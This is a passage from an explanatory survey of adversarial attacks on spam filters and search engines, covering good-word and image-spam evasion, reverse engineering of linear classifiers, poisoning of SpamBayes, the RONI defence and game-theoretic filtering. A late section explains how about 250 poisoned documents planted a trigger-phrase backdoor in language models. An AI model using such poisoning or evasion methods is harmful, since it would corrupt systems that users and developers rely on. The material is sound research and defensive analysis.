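| Strongest innocent words found by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but much easier to beat once the attacker could test words on it. The word that counted most strongly toward marking a message as legitimate supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to pass, compared with 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. Fitting the weights closely to the labels had given some words a great deal of influence. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

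Sending about 62,000 test messages can be worthwhile for a spammer who wants to send 10 million, but even 10,000 tests might not be worth the effort to get past a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A small company's filter is therefore safer than a large provider's, even if the two are identical. Large providers also have more trouble hiding which messages they block, because a spammer can open an account and see what reaches the inbox.

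### How far retraining helped

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain the right words. The filter could also sometimes misclassify messages on purpose to confuse anyone testing it, but an attacker could repeat each test and use the most common result, and the deliberate errors would also affect real users.

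Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. To test it, they set aside 5,000 messages and added innocent words, one at a time, to each spam message among them until it got through or had received 100 words. The words came from a list of 1,000 found by one of their two testing methods. They then retrained the filters with these altered messages included, duplicated to give them extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages.

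Before retraining, the attacks made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on how the attacker had found the words, and made the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, with a loss of at most 0.15%.

This is an impressive recovery, but the simulated spammer did not look for new words after the filter changed, as a real one could by running the tests again. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also depends on users reporting the spam that gets through, so some people always receive the first messages of a new attack.

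### Which tricks spread and which died out

Geoff Hulten and colleagues at Microsoft compared real spam from 2003 and 2004 that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. According to conference notes on Apache's SpamAssassin wiki, the average message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam with disguised words reached 20% in 2004. Spammers also extended the good-word attack to web addresses by adding links to respectable sites to make their messages look better. The share of spam with such links rose from zero to 10%.

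Spammers stopped using tricks that filters could easily detect. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with their numeric codes. An honest sender has no reason to write an "e" that way, so the code was good evidence of spam, and by 2004 the trick was gone. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with comments or other markup rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word like this, and a filter that recognises one may miss others.

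Graham-Cumming reported a somewhat different trend in a 2004 talk. In 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004, he found that the comment trick was declining and messages with no tricks were becoming more common. His sample is hard to compare with the Hotmail one because they came from different mail and Hotmail's category included more than comments. Spammers may also have been dividing into those who put more effort into each message and those who stopped using tricks.

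In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb compared changes in spam to biological evolution. Some tricks became extinct once filters could detect them. Others coexisted with the filters, meaning spammers kept using them even though filters tested for them. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years. They formally defined both patterns and a third for trends too complex to fit either.

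Both studies detected tricks by running messages through SpamAssassin, so they could count only tricks that someone had already written a test for. A new trick that worked perfectly would not have appeared in their figures. Coexistence is also hard to interpret. Spammers may have kept using an old trick because it still beat other people's filters, or because their mailing software did it automatically and they never turned it off.

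### Image spam

Disguised text is hard to read and makes a message look less trustworthy, according to slides from the 2006 Virus Bulletin conference. Filters' scores do not measure these drawbacks for spammers. The slides conclude that the best way to defeat a text filter is to use no text at all.

Image spam hid the sales pitch from text filters by putting it in a picture. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates its invention to 2005, but Graham-Cumming's catalogue already included image-only mail in January 2003. The trick was probably rare at first and became popular once text filters had improved. A picture of the word "viagra" adds nothing to the score of a filter that sums word weights. The spammer could then fill the rest of the message with innocent text, combining both forms of evasion without making the advertisement any harder to read.

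At first, spammers usually kept the picture on a web server and put only a link to it in the message. This used little bandwidth, because most people never opened the message and so never downloaded the picture. When mail providers began to block remote images, spammers responded by putting the pictures in the messages themselves, which made every copy larger.

Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), by an analyst who had worked on filters since 2004, describes a spam campaign that grew enormously in 2006. It was far larger than any he and his colleagues had seen, and the first major one in his experience that was good at getting past filters.

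Millions of spam messages carried the same picture, so filter makers computed a short signature from each known spam image and blocked any message containing an image with the same signature. Spammers responded by changing a few pixels in each copy, which was enough to change a simple signature. Some also cut the picture into pieces that the mail program reassembled on the screen.

Filter makers also tried optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into text that an ordinary filter can classify. This took a lot of computing for a busy mail server, and spammers added random dots and lines to confuse the software. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the resulting images looked like CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that web sites used to keep out spammers' programs. Both relied on people reading distorted text better than software could.

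Researchers next trained classifiers that used simple visual properties of an image, rather than the words in it, to distinguish spam from pictures that people send to their friends. The noise that defeated character recognition did not necessarily fool these classifiers, and could even help them identify spam, much as a strange spelling reveals a disguised word.

Image spam later declined. The Microsoft analyst says most filters had adapted to it, which is probably part of the reason. But nobody has separated the effect of the filters from the cost of sending larger messages or from spammers finding something more profitable to do.

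### Attacks on current filters

Many filters in current research use neural networks, which do more than add up one weight for each word. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, built six such filters, including one based on DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on general text. They attacked the filters by changing characters, words and sentences, and by using whole paragraphs written by AI. The attacks did not require knowing how a filter worked inside. The researchers also developed new ways to score how much each word affected the verdict, and used these scores to choose which words to change.

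Earlier results they review show that misspelling can still be very effective. A program called DeepWordBug finds the words that matter most to a neural network and makes small changes to their letters. On a collection of mail based on messages from the energy company Enron, these changes reduced a filter's accuracy from 99% to 40%. Like naive Bayes, a model that works with whole words does not recognise the new spellings.

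Adding words also still works. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe experiments by Özkan and colleagues on naive Bayes and another traditional classifier. In those experiments, adding or substituting words greatly reduced accuracy, while disguising words had only a limited effect. This seems to conflict with the DeepWordBug result. The results may differ because DeepWordBug targets the most important words, or because the two studies attacked different kinds of filter.

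These experiments probably overstate the danger to a large mail provider. Hotoğlu and colleagues used three public collections, the newest from 2007, and an attack on a filter that reads only text does not have to get past checks on the sender. They report that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure suggests that fooling a laboratory filter is easier than reaching an inbox, though it does not measure how well Gmail resists a sender who is trying to beat it.

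The lists of innocent words that spammers added to their messages used to look like gibberish. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a language model could turn such a list into sentences, and Wittel and Wu had raised a similar idea the year before. Current models can do this easily. They can also write every copy differently, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise a message it has seen before.

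Graham answered that spammers who use such tricks still have to make their sales pitch. This requirement is less of an obstacle to fraud, since a fake request to pay an invoice can use the same words as a genuine one. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite FBI figures of 21,489 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses in 2023 for business email compromise, a type of fraud that targets companies' payments.

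## Probing a secret system and corrupting its training data

A spammer can probe a filter by sending test messages and watching which ones arrive, which reveals information about the filter without changing it. In poisoning, the spammer changes the filter by putting false information into the mail it learns from. Both attacks use channels that the system needs for its ordinary work, but a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

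### A taxonomy of attacks on learning systems

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks by three properties in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). An attack is causative if the attacker influences the training data, and exploratory if he only studies or exploits the finished classifier. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the classifier, while an availability attack causes so many errors that people can no longer use the system, which for a mail filter mostly means losing legitimate mail. Attacks also range from targeted, aimed at one particular item, to indiscriminate.

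That paper's running example was a program that watches a computer network for break-ins. Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gave examples from email.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The spammer sends harmless messages containing the words of a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept them | The spammer fills spam with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
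| Exploratory | The spammer disguises incriminating words or adds innocent ones | The spammer forges the victim's address on a large mailing, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

In a hypothetical causative integrity attack, a spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages. If it learns the earlier one as legitimate mail, it will tend to accept the advertisement too. The attack would be harder if the advertisement contained "Viagra", which already counts heavily as a sign of spam.

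The forged-address attack hardly involves the classifier. Barreno and colleagues found few real cases of exploratory availability attacks, which disrupt a learning system without interfering with its training. They suspected that attackers have easier ways to disrupt a service.

Adding good words to a message is an exploratory attack. So is building a link farm, since PageRank has no training data to corrupt. Later researchers usually call causative attacks "poisoning". *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, applies the idea to another type of classifier.

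### Decision trees for four secret engines

The search engines of the 1990s kept their ranking formulas secret but answered anyone's queries. Pringle, Allison and Dowe (1998) used those answers as training data in *What is a tall poppy among web pages?*. As far as anyone knows, the engines' formulas were written by hand, so in this case the people probing the system were the ones using machine learning.

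The researchers took their queries from a page where the search engine Magellan displayed what its users were searching for at that moment. A program collected 60,000 searches over several weeks, and the researchers picked 50 single words from them at random, including "leukemia", "poultry" and "screensavers". They entered each word into AltaVista, Excite, Infoseek and Lycos and downloaded up to 200 results, for up to 10,000 pages per engine. For each query, they also needed pages that the engine had indexed but not returned for that query. They could not get a list of these from any engine, so they used pages that the same engine had returned for other queries.

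For every page, a program recorded eight attributes. Five were counts of the query word in the page's address, title, meta tags, first heading and whole text. The other three were the lengths of the title, the first heading and the page. A learning program then built a decision tree that predicted from these attributes whether the engine had returned the page. To avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, it searched for the tree that gave the shortest total description of the results, including the length of the tree. An extra branch was therefore justified only if it shortened the rest of the description by more than it lengthened the tree.

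In every tree, the most important test was whether the page contained the query word. The trees for Lycos and AltaVista then split the pages that contained it as follows.

| Engine | Pages containing the query word | Returned | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycos | Up to 14 kilobytes | 4,494 | 33 |
| Lycos | Longer, with up to 171 uses of the word | 449 | 16 |
| Lycos | Longer, with more uses | 83 | 99 |
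| AltaVista | Up to 14 kilobytes | 5,993 | 62 |
| AltaVista | Longer, with fewer than 120 uses | 566 | 27 |
| AltaVista | Longer, with more uses | 46 | 105 |

Very heavy repetition apparently hurt a page on both engines. Pringle and colleagues warned readers not to take the thresholds literally, because the learning program had placed them between values that happened to occur in the data. Lycos's code, for example, probably contained no test for 171.

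On Infoseek, having a query word in the title helped a page. One branch of Infoseek's tree held 15 pages with the word 12 or more times in their meta tags, and Infoseek had returned none of them. This agreed with its public warning that it ignored meta tags that used a word more than six times. Excite's tree was the most complex. The researchers concluded that Excite ignored meta tags.

These conclusions rest on only part of the data. Most of the pages that Lycos had not returned for a query lacked the query word, so their exclusion was predictable without an experiment. Only 148 of them contained the word, compared with 5,026 of the returned pages, and all the more detailed findings about Lycos depend on those 148. Another 3,500 returned pages lacked the word, mostly because they had moved or disappeared since Lycos indexed them.

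The trees also did not explain the ranking. They predicted whether a page would be among the 200 or so results, but a promoter wanted a page to be among the first ten. The researchers could not detect cloaking, because their program received only the version of a page shown to visitors, but they hoped it was rare.

### Infoseek's published scores

Infoseek showed a percentage score beside each result, so it revealed more about its ranking than the other engines did. To find out how it calculated the score, Pringle and colleagues invented a word and chose seven places on a page to put it: the title, the keywords tag, the description tag, the first heading, and the beginning, middle and end of the text. They made a page for every combination of places, 2⁷ = 128 pages in total, and submitted them to the major engines. No other page on the web contained the word, so a search for it could return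 only their pages.

They then fitted a linear formula to the scores:

score ≈ c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

Here x₁ is 1 if the word is in the first place and 0 otherwise, w₁ is the number of points this place adds, and c is a constant. The title had the largest weight. The constant was 48.19, and the errors had a standard deviation of 3.19 points. When the researchers set the constant to zero, the standard deviation rose to 18.58.

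Three months after they submitted the pages, Infoseek had indexed only 32 of the 128, and no other engine had indexed a significant number. Estimating eight numbers from 32 pages leaves room for error, and one page scored 39%, well below the fitted formula's minimum. Still, the experiment recovered the approximate shape of a secret formula from outside. The long wait was an obstacle to anyone who wanted to do the same for profit. Unlike a spammer, who can test a mail filter in minutes, a promoter who changed a page in 1998 might wait months to see the effect.

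Pringle and colleagues thought the engines were right to say little about how they caught web spam, because publishing the steps would only move the "game" to finding ways around them. A companion paper, *The hunter and the hunted* (Dowe, Allison and Pringle, 1998), described the race between pages and engines as an ongoing evolutionary process. David Peterschmidt of the search company Inktomi similarly spoke of "a constant gaming" between his engineers and the people who wrote pages, according to The Independent's *The Web untangled*.

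### Google in 2005

Seven years later, Bifet, Castillo and colleagues (2005), in *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking*, tried to predict the order of Google's results. They used 48 queries in four groups: artists' names, US states, six-word queries about statistics, and phrases that attract web spam, such as "free ringtones" and "cheap software". For each result they measured features of its text, formatting and links, including the 0-to-10 PageRank score shown in Google's browser toolbar.

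Google published no scores, so the researchers worked with pairs of pages. Suppose Google calculates a page's score as w · u, where u is the list of the page's features and w is a list of weights. It ranks page v above page u when

w · v > w · u, or equally, w · (v − u) > 0

Every pair of results therefore gives one example of a difference that should be positive. A learning program can look for weights that make as many of these differences positive as possible. The researchers trained their models on seven queries from each group, used two to choose between versions, and tested the final model on the remaining three.

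| Queries | Pairs in the right order on the test queries | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Artists | 63.7% | Three features |
| US states | 64.6% | Number of incoming links only |
| Likely web spam | 62.5% | Ten features |
| Statistics | 67.5% | Three features |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Pages far apart in the ranking were easier to predict, at 69% to 78%. Elaborate models barely improved on the single strongest feature, which varied by type of query. It was how closely the text matched the query for the statistics queries, and incoming links for the state queries. No feature predicted much for the phrases that attracted web spam, so a promoter who worked on just one feature would probably have gained little there.

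Bifet and colleagues doubted that more data or more visible features would help much, because Google was probably using evidence that outsiders could not see, such as records of what users searched for, the age of links, how often a page changed, and the exact PageRank behind the rounded number in the toolbar. Google may also have ranked different kinds of query differently, or adjusted some results by hand. It also limited probing by allowing each user only 1,000 automated queries a day, with ten results each.

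They criticised Pringle and colleagues for not testing their models on separate data. The objection is fair, since a model can fit the pages it was trained on and fail on others. But the first study predicted which pages an engine returned, while the second predicted their order, which is harder. The drop from the clean trees of 1998 to 65% in 2005 therefore does not prove that search engines had become harder to work out. The list of hidden evidence better supports that conclusion, because a promoter can count words on a competitor's page but cannot see Google's query records.

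### Finding the cheapest message that passes

A spammer needs only one message that gets through and still sells the product, so he does not have to know the filter's whole formula. In 2005 Lowd and Meek turned this into a mathematical problem, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. This work is separate from their experiments with good words.

The attacker has an ideal message, such as a plain advertisement, that the filter blocks. Every change makes the message less valuable to him, since a garbled advertisement sells less. He can send any message to the filter and learn whether it passes. According to Barreno and colleagues, he is assumed to know which features the filter uses and to have one message that it blocks and one that it accepts, but to know nothing else about its training data. He has to find the message that passes with the least loss of value, without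 using an enormous number of queries.

Lowd and Meek solved it for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters are both of this kind. Let a be the ideal message, x an altered one, and t the threshold. Then

the filter accepts x if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ t

cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − a₁| + … + cₙ|xₙ − aₙ|

where cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Write C* for the lowest cost of any message that passes.

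If features can take any value, the lowest-cost plan is to change only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost, which is the one with the largest |wᵢ|/cᵢ. The attacker can compare the weights by varying one feature at a time and finding the point where the classification changes. Each query halves the range that could contain that point, so 20 queries narrow it to a millionth of its original size. The resulting message has a cost of at most (1 + ε)C*, and the attacker can make ε as small as he likes with more queries.

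The attack is harder when the filter checks only whether each word is present or absent, because the attacker can only add or remove whole words. He starts from the accepted message, which differs from the advertisement in many words. At each step he tries to undo one difference, or to replace two differences with a single new one, and keeps the result if the filter still accepts it. He stops when no such step works. If all changes count equally, the final message is guaranteed to differ from the advertisement by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter (2C*).

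Suppose the advertisement has to lose 3.1 points to pass, and the spammer has a version with three innocent words that each take off 1.1 points. Removing any one of them leaves a reduction of only 2.2 points, so the filter would block the message. But if he replaces two of them with one innocent word that takes off 3.2 points, the total reduction is 4.3. He can then remove the last weak word, and the message still passes with one innocent word instead of three.

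The procedure can stop too early, but never with more than twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose the best possible message needs k changes and the attacker has stopped with more than 2k. Apart from any changes the two messages share, his two weakest changes together contribute less than the strongest change in the best message. He could still replace those two with that one, so the procedure had not finished. The number of queries grows as a fixed power of the number of words, whereas the work of trying every combination would double with each additional word.

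The guarantee assumes that the filter stays the same and returns its true classification for every query. It does not cover filters that combine features in more complicated ways than a linear filter does. Within those limits, an attacker who sends enough test messages can overcome the secrecy of a linear filter's weights.

### What secrecy delays and what it costs

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues were sceptical about relying on secrecy. Following standard practice in computer security, they assumed that an attacker knows which learning method a system uses. The attacker can also infer a good deal about the training data from knowing what ordinary mail looks like, so they thought it unclear how much hiding the data would help. Hiding the list of features may be realistic for a system with few installations, but it was unrealistic for Outlook's junk-mail rules, which Microsoft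 had put on every customer's disk.

Restricting the feedback spammers receive is more promising. A mail system can refuse to load remote images and stop returning blocked messages to their senders, though a spammer with an account on the system can still see which messages get through.

The 2006 paper also suggests having the system give misleading responses so that an attacker believes a certain trick works, then watching for people who use it. A sudden cluster of messages just on either side of the threshold may also reveal probing. The researchers called these ideas speculative and had not tested them.

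Secrecy about ranking rules also hindered honest web authors, a problem that mail filters mostly avoided. For *Rising to the Top*, Turner and Brackbill tested whether meta tags would make pages of agricultural statistics easier to find. They wrote 20 test documents on subjects such as poultry and cotton, with different combinations of tags, and searched for them on AltaVista and Infoseek. They weren't trying to deceive anyone, but they still had to experiment on the engines as a promoter would.

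Pringle and colleagues used their trees to advise honest authors to write informative titles and headings, put important terms in the meta tags without repeating them too often, and use a term in full where they would normally write "it". The last suggestion makes the prose slightly worse for readers to raise the term's count. Secrecy also gave spammers something to sell, and the paper mentions junk mail that offered to reveal "Search Engine Secrets" for $49.95.

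The critic Matthew Fuller (1999) called the search engine a "black box" and saw a conflict between making it predictable for its users and protecting the company's commercial interests. Secrecy also seems to favour the wrong authors. Discovering a rule takes everyone about the same amount of work, but a promoter can apply it to thousands of pages, while a librarian may have only one. The best argument for secrecy is that it delays promoters, which is worthwhile if the engine changes its formula faster than they can work it out. The three-month wait for Infoseek's index suggests this was possible.

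### How senders come to write part of the training set

A spam filter must learn from new mail or it soon falls behind, so its owner retrains it, perhaps every week. The new training data is mail that other people chose to send. The Berkeley group's *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) examined what an attacker could do by sending some of that mail.

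Their attacks work even if every message is labelled correctly. If the filter's owner retrains it on all incoming mail, the attacker's messages enter the training set automatically. If users sort the mail by hand, they correctly mark his messages as spam, and the filter learns from them. Training only on the filter's mistakes is safer, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the filter gets wrong. To keep the tests realistic, the researchers let the attacker control the body of a message but not its headers, and assumed that users always labelled his messages as spam.

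The attacker's mail always counts as spam, so it can train the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, but it cannot directly train the filter to accept spam. A spammer might want this because a user who keeps losing real mail will turn the filter off and see all the advertisements. A dishonest contractor might want to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client.

The researchers attacked SpamBayes, one of the free filters that Wittel and Wu had tested. It gives each word a score between 0, for legitimate mail, and 1, for spam. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the score is

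P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into one message score. By default, a message that scores above 0.9 is labeled spam, one at or below 0.15 is labeled legitimate, and anything in between is labeled "unsure".

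### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, each message the attacker sends contains an entire dictionary. After the filter trains on these messages, it treats every word in the dictionary as a stronger sign of spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 100 more. The formula gives these results for three invented words.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
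|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Less common | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Rare | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The attack mostly affects rarer words, such as names and technical terms, which best identify legitimate mail. Graham had relied on these words to make a personal filter hard to beat. The attack barely affects common words, which gave the filter little information anyway.

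The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 messages based on Enron's mail. They tried two real word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With that list, 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

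The 2010 paper gives a fuller breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages. There, 1% is about ten messages.

| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail delivered | Unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (a theoretical limit) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The same attacks raised the share of spam that the filter caught from 80% to at least 98%. An administrator who measured only how much spam got through would have concluded that the filter had improved.

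The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 attack messages contained between six and seven times as many words as the whole original training set. At that ratio, 101 messages contained more than three times as many, so about three quarters of the words came from the attacker's 1% of messages. Each attack message was roughly 300 times as long as an average one. The experiment did not account for users noticing the unusual length and deleting the messages.

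Justin Mason (2008), who created the SpamAssassin filter, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the study in *interesting paper* and suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from any one message. With a limit of 300 words, an attacker would have to send 300 messages to get 90,000 words into the training set once. Doing so 100 times would take 30,000 messages, three times as many as the training set contained. Mason added that a technical report had described a very similar attack in 2004, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. This is one expert's impression, but it fits the fact that these were laboratory attacks. Most spammers wanted to deliver advertisements, and adding good words to their messages did that more directly than corrupting the training data.

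### The focused attack

The contractor in the example wants to block only one message, a rival's bid. He sends the client spam containing words he expects in the bid, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. These messages can be short, so a limit on length does not stop them, and the rest of the client's mail still arrives normally.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 messages. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Well-informed attacks kept the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time.

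Guessing some of the target message's words is enough because words in the attack messages rise sharply in spam score, while the target's other words fall only slightly. Those other words fall because the attack adds spam messages that do not contain them.

### Testing a message before learning from it

The main defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The system trains one small filter without the new message and another with it, then compares their performance on a set of correctly labelled messages. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the system excludes it from the training data.

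In the first trial, RONI identified every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message caused the small filter to classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly, on average, in a test set of 50 messages. No ordinary spam message caused a drop of more than 4.4.

In the larger 2010 trial, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless training mail. When there was no attack, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95%, though it raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Training took about 100 times as long. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which a filter most needs to learn from, because they look so different from earlier spam.

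RONI gave much less protection against focused attacks. This table shows how often the target email still arrived when the attacker controlled 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target delivered without RONI | Target delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

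A focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify a particular message that has not arrived yet. RONI's test messages do not resemble that message, so the filter's performance on them hardly changes. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

The second defence adjusted the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even if the scores are wrong. The system trains on half the mail and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In the tests, it never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it rated almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training mail came from the attacker. The user would have had to sort the spam by hand.

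### Limits on what a poisoner can do

Mathematicians had asked how much false data a learner can survive well before anyone attacked SpamBayes. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Suppose a learner has to reach an error rate of at most ε. An attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this if

β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

To cause an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs to control just under 1% of the training examples. This is a worst case in which the attacker can write any example and choose its label, so it does not predict what will happen to a particular filter. But it rules out a general method that guarantees high accuracy no matter how much of its training data an attacker writes.

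A cautious owner might train the system only on items that it already classifies as normal. The 2006 paper analyses a simple detector of this kind, which accepts anything within a distance R of the average of its past data and then adds it to that data. An attacker who wants the detector to accept something far away can place each new item at the edge of the accepted region, which pulls the average towards the target.

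If the detector starts with N honest items, the attacker's first item moves the average by R/(N + 1), the second by R/(N + 2), and so on. After M items, the average has moved by about R × ln(1 + M/N). To move it by D times the radius, he therefore needs at least

M ≥ N × (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 honest items at the start, moving the average by one radius takes about 1,700 attack items, two radii take 6,400, and three take 19,000. The caution does not stop a patient attacker, but the number of attack items needed rises exponentially with the distance. The calculation assumes that no honest data arrives during the attack. In practice, honest data would arrive and pull the average back.

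### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Strangers write much of the training data for large language models too, because companies collect text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained the trigger phrase followed by random text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

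About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share of poisoned text the attacker needed fell as the models grew, to about 0.00016% of the training text for the largest.

This looks far more alarming than the 1% in the SpamBayes experiments, but the two attacks had different aims. The dictionary attack tried to change the meaning of words that thousands of legitimate messages already used, so the attacker had to outweigh all that honest evidence. A trigger phrase that nobody else uses has no honest evidence behind it. SpamBayes would show the same effect. With its correction for rare words, the score of a word that occurs in N spam messages and no legitimate ones is

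f(w) = (s × x + N)/(s + N)

where x is the score that the filter assumes for an unknown word and s is the strength of that assumption. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, nine messages raise the score to 0.95, whether the training set contains ten thousand messages or ten million. A neural network does not calculate its answers with this formula, so the comparison explains why a fixed number of documents is plausible, not why it was 250.

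The behaviour planted in the study was deliberately harmless. The result does not establish that 250 documents could plant something more complicated, such as writing insecure code, or that the behaviour would survive a company's later training. An attacker also has to get his documents into the data that a company uses for training. If he succeeds, the poisoning is hard to find for the same reason that RONI missed most focused attacks: the model behaves normally on every test that does not contain the trigger phrase.

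## Opponents who adapt: drift, games and strategic behaviour

A filter can lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to beat it. The products that spammers advertise go in and out of fashion, and the amount of spam varies from day to day. Researchers call this drift, meaning that the data changes over time for reasons unrelated to the filter. An adaptive adversary, by contrast, observes the defence and changes behaviour in response. Both make old training data less useful, but retraining on newer mail works much better against drift than against an adversary.

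### Drift in ordinary mail

Fawcett illustrated drift with figures from Kristian Eide, who had counted his own mail for a month while comparing spam filters. On some days 32% of it was spam, and on others as much as 90%. The proportion shifted because spammers and his correspondents sent their mail independently of each other, not because anyone was responding to Eide's filters.

These swings are large enough to change a naive Bayes filter's decisions. The prior log-odds are ln(0.32/0.68) = −0.8 on the quietest day and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 on the worst. A message whose words contribute 5 points should therefore total 4.2 on the quietest day, below the 6.9 threshold that Sahami and colleagues used, and 7.2 on the worst day, above it. The swings also make filters harder to compare, since one that performs better than another when 80% of the mail is spam may perform worse when 40% is.

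The topics of spam also changed over time. Fawcett looked for sudden jumps in word frequency in an archive of spam from 2002. "Free" and "click" recurred through the year, while "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" jumped in a single week, when a wave of messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. In April 2003, spammers sent out large numbers of advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for spotting spam.

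Spammers would have written "Lagos" even without filters, because the story required it, but they wrote "v.ia.g.ra" only to get past a filter.

### Why tests on a fixed collection miss both

Researchers often tested filters on a fixed collection of messages, divided at random into training and test mail. This mixes the dates, so the filter has usually seen some messages on every topic before the test begins. According to Fawcett, many of the standard collections had no reliable dates, so nobody could have put the messages in order. Each collection also had a fixed share of spam, which ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across published studies.

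A dated collection would solve the problem of drift. A researcher could train a filter on mail from January to June and test it on mail from July. But the test would not show how spammers respond to the filter, because they wrote July's messages before it existed.

Learning from examples relies on future mail resembling past mail. Under drift, it roughly does over short periods, whichever filter the user installs. An adaptive adversary, however, changes the mail in response to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that programs designed for drift do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Collecting more old mail does not help, because it contains no responses to a filter that nobody has used yet. Retraining can catch up with a slow opponent, as it did in Lowd and Meek's experiment with innocent words, but always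 after the opponent has already used the trick.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues wanted a filter that would anticipate the spammer's response, so they described filtering as a game between two players, each with its own gains and losses. In their experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for letting a spam message through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the test, for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost points for every change made to it. The framework can also include a penalty for measuring features, which matters little for email but a great deal for something like counter-terrorism.

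The game proceeds in three moves. First, the filter learns ordinary naive Bayes from mail that nobody has tampered with. With a penalty of 10, it blocks a message if the odds of spam are above

(1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5

The numerator is the loss from blocking a legitimate message instead of delivering it, and the denominator is the loss from delivering spam instead of blocking it.

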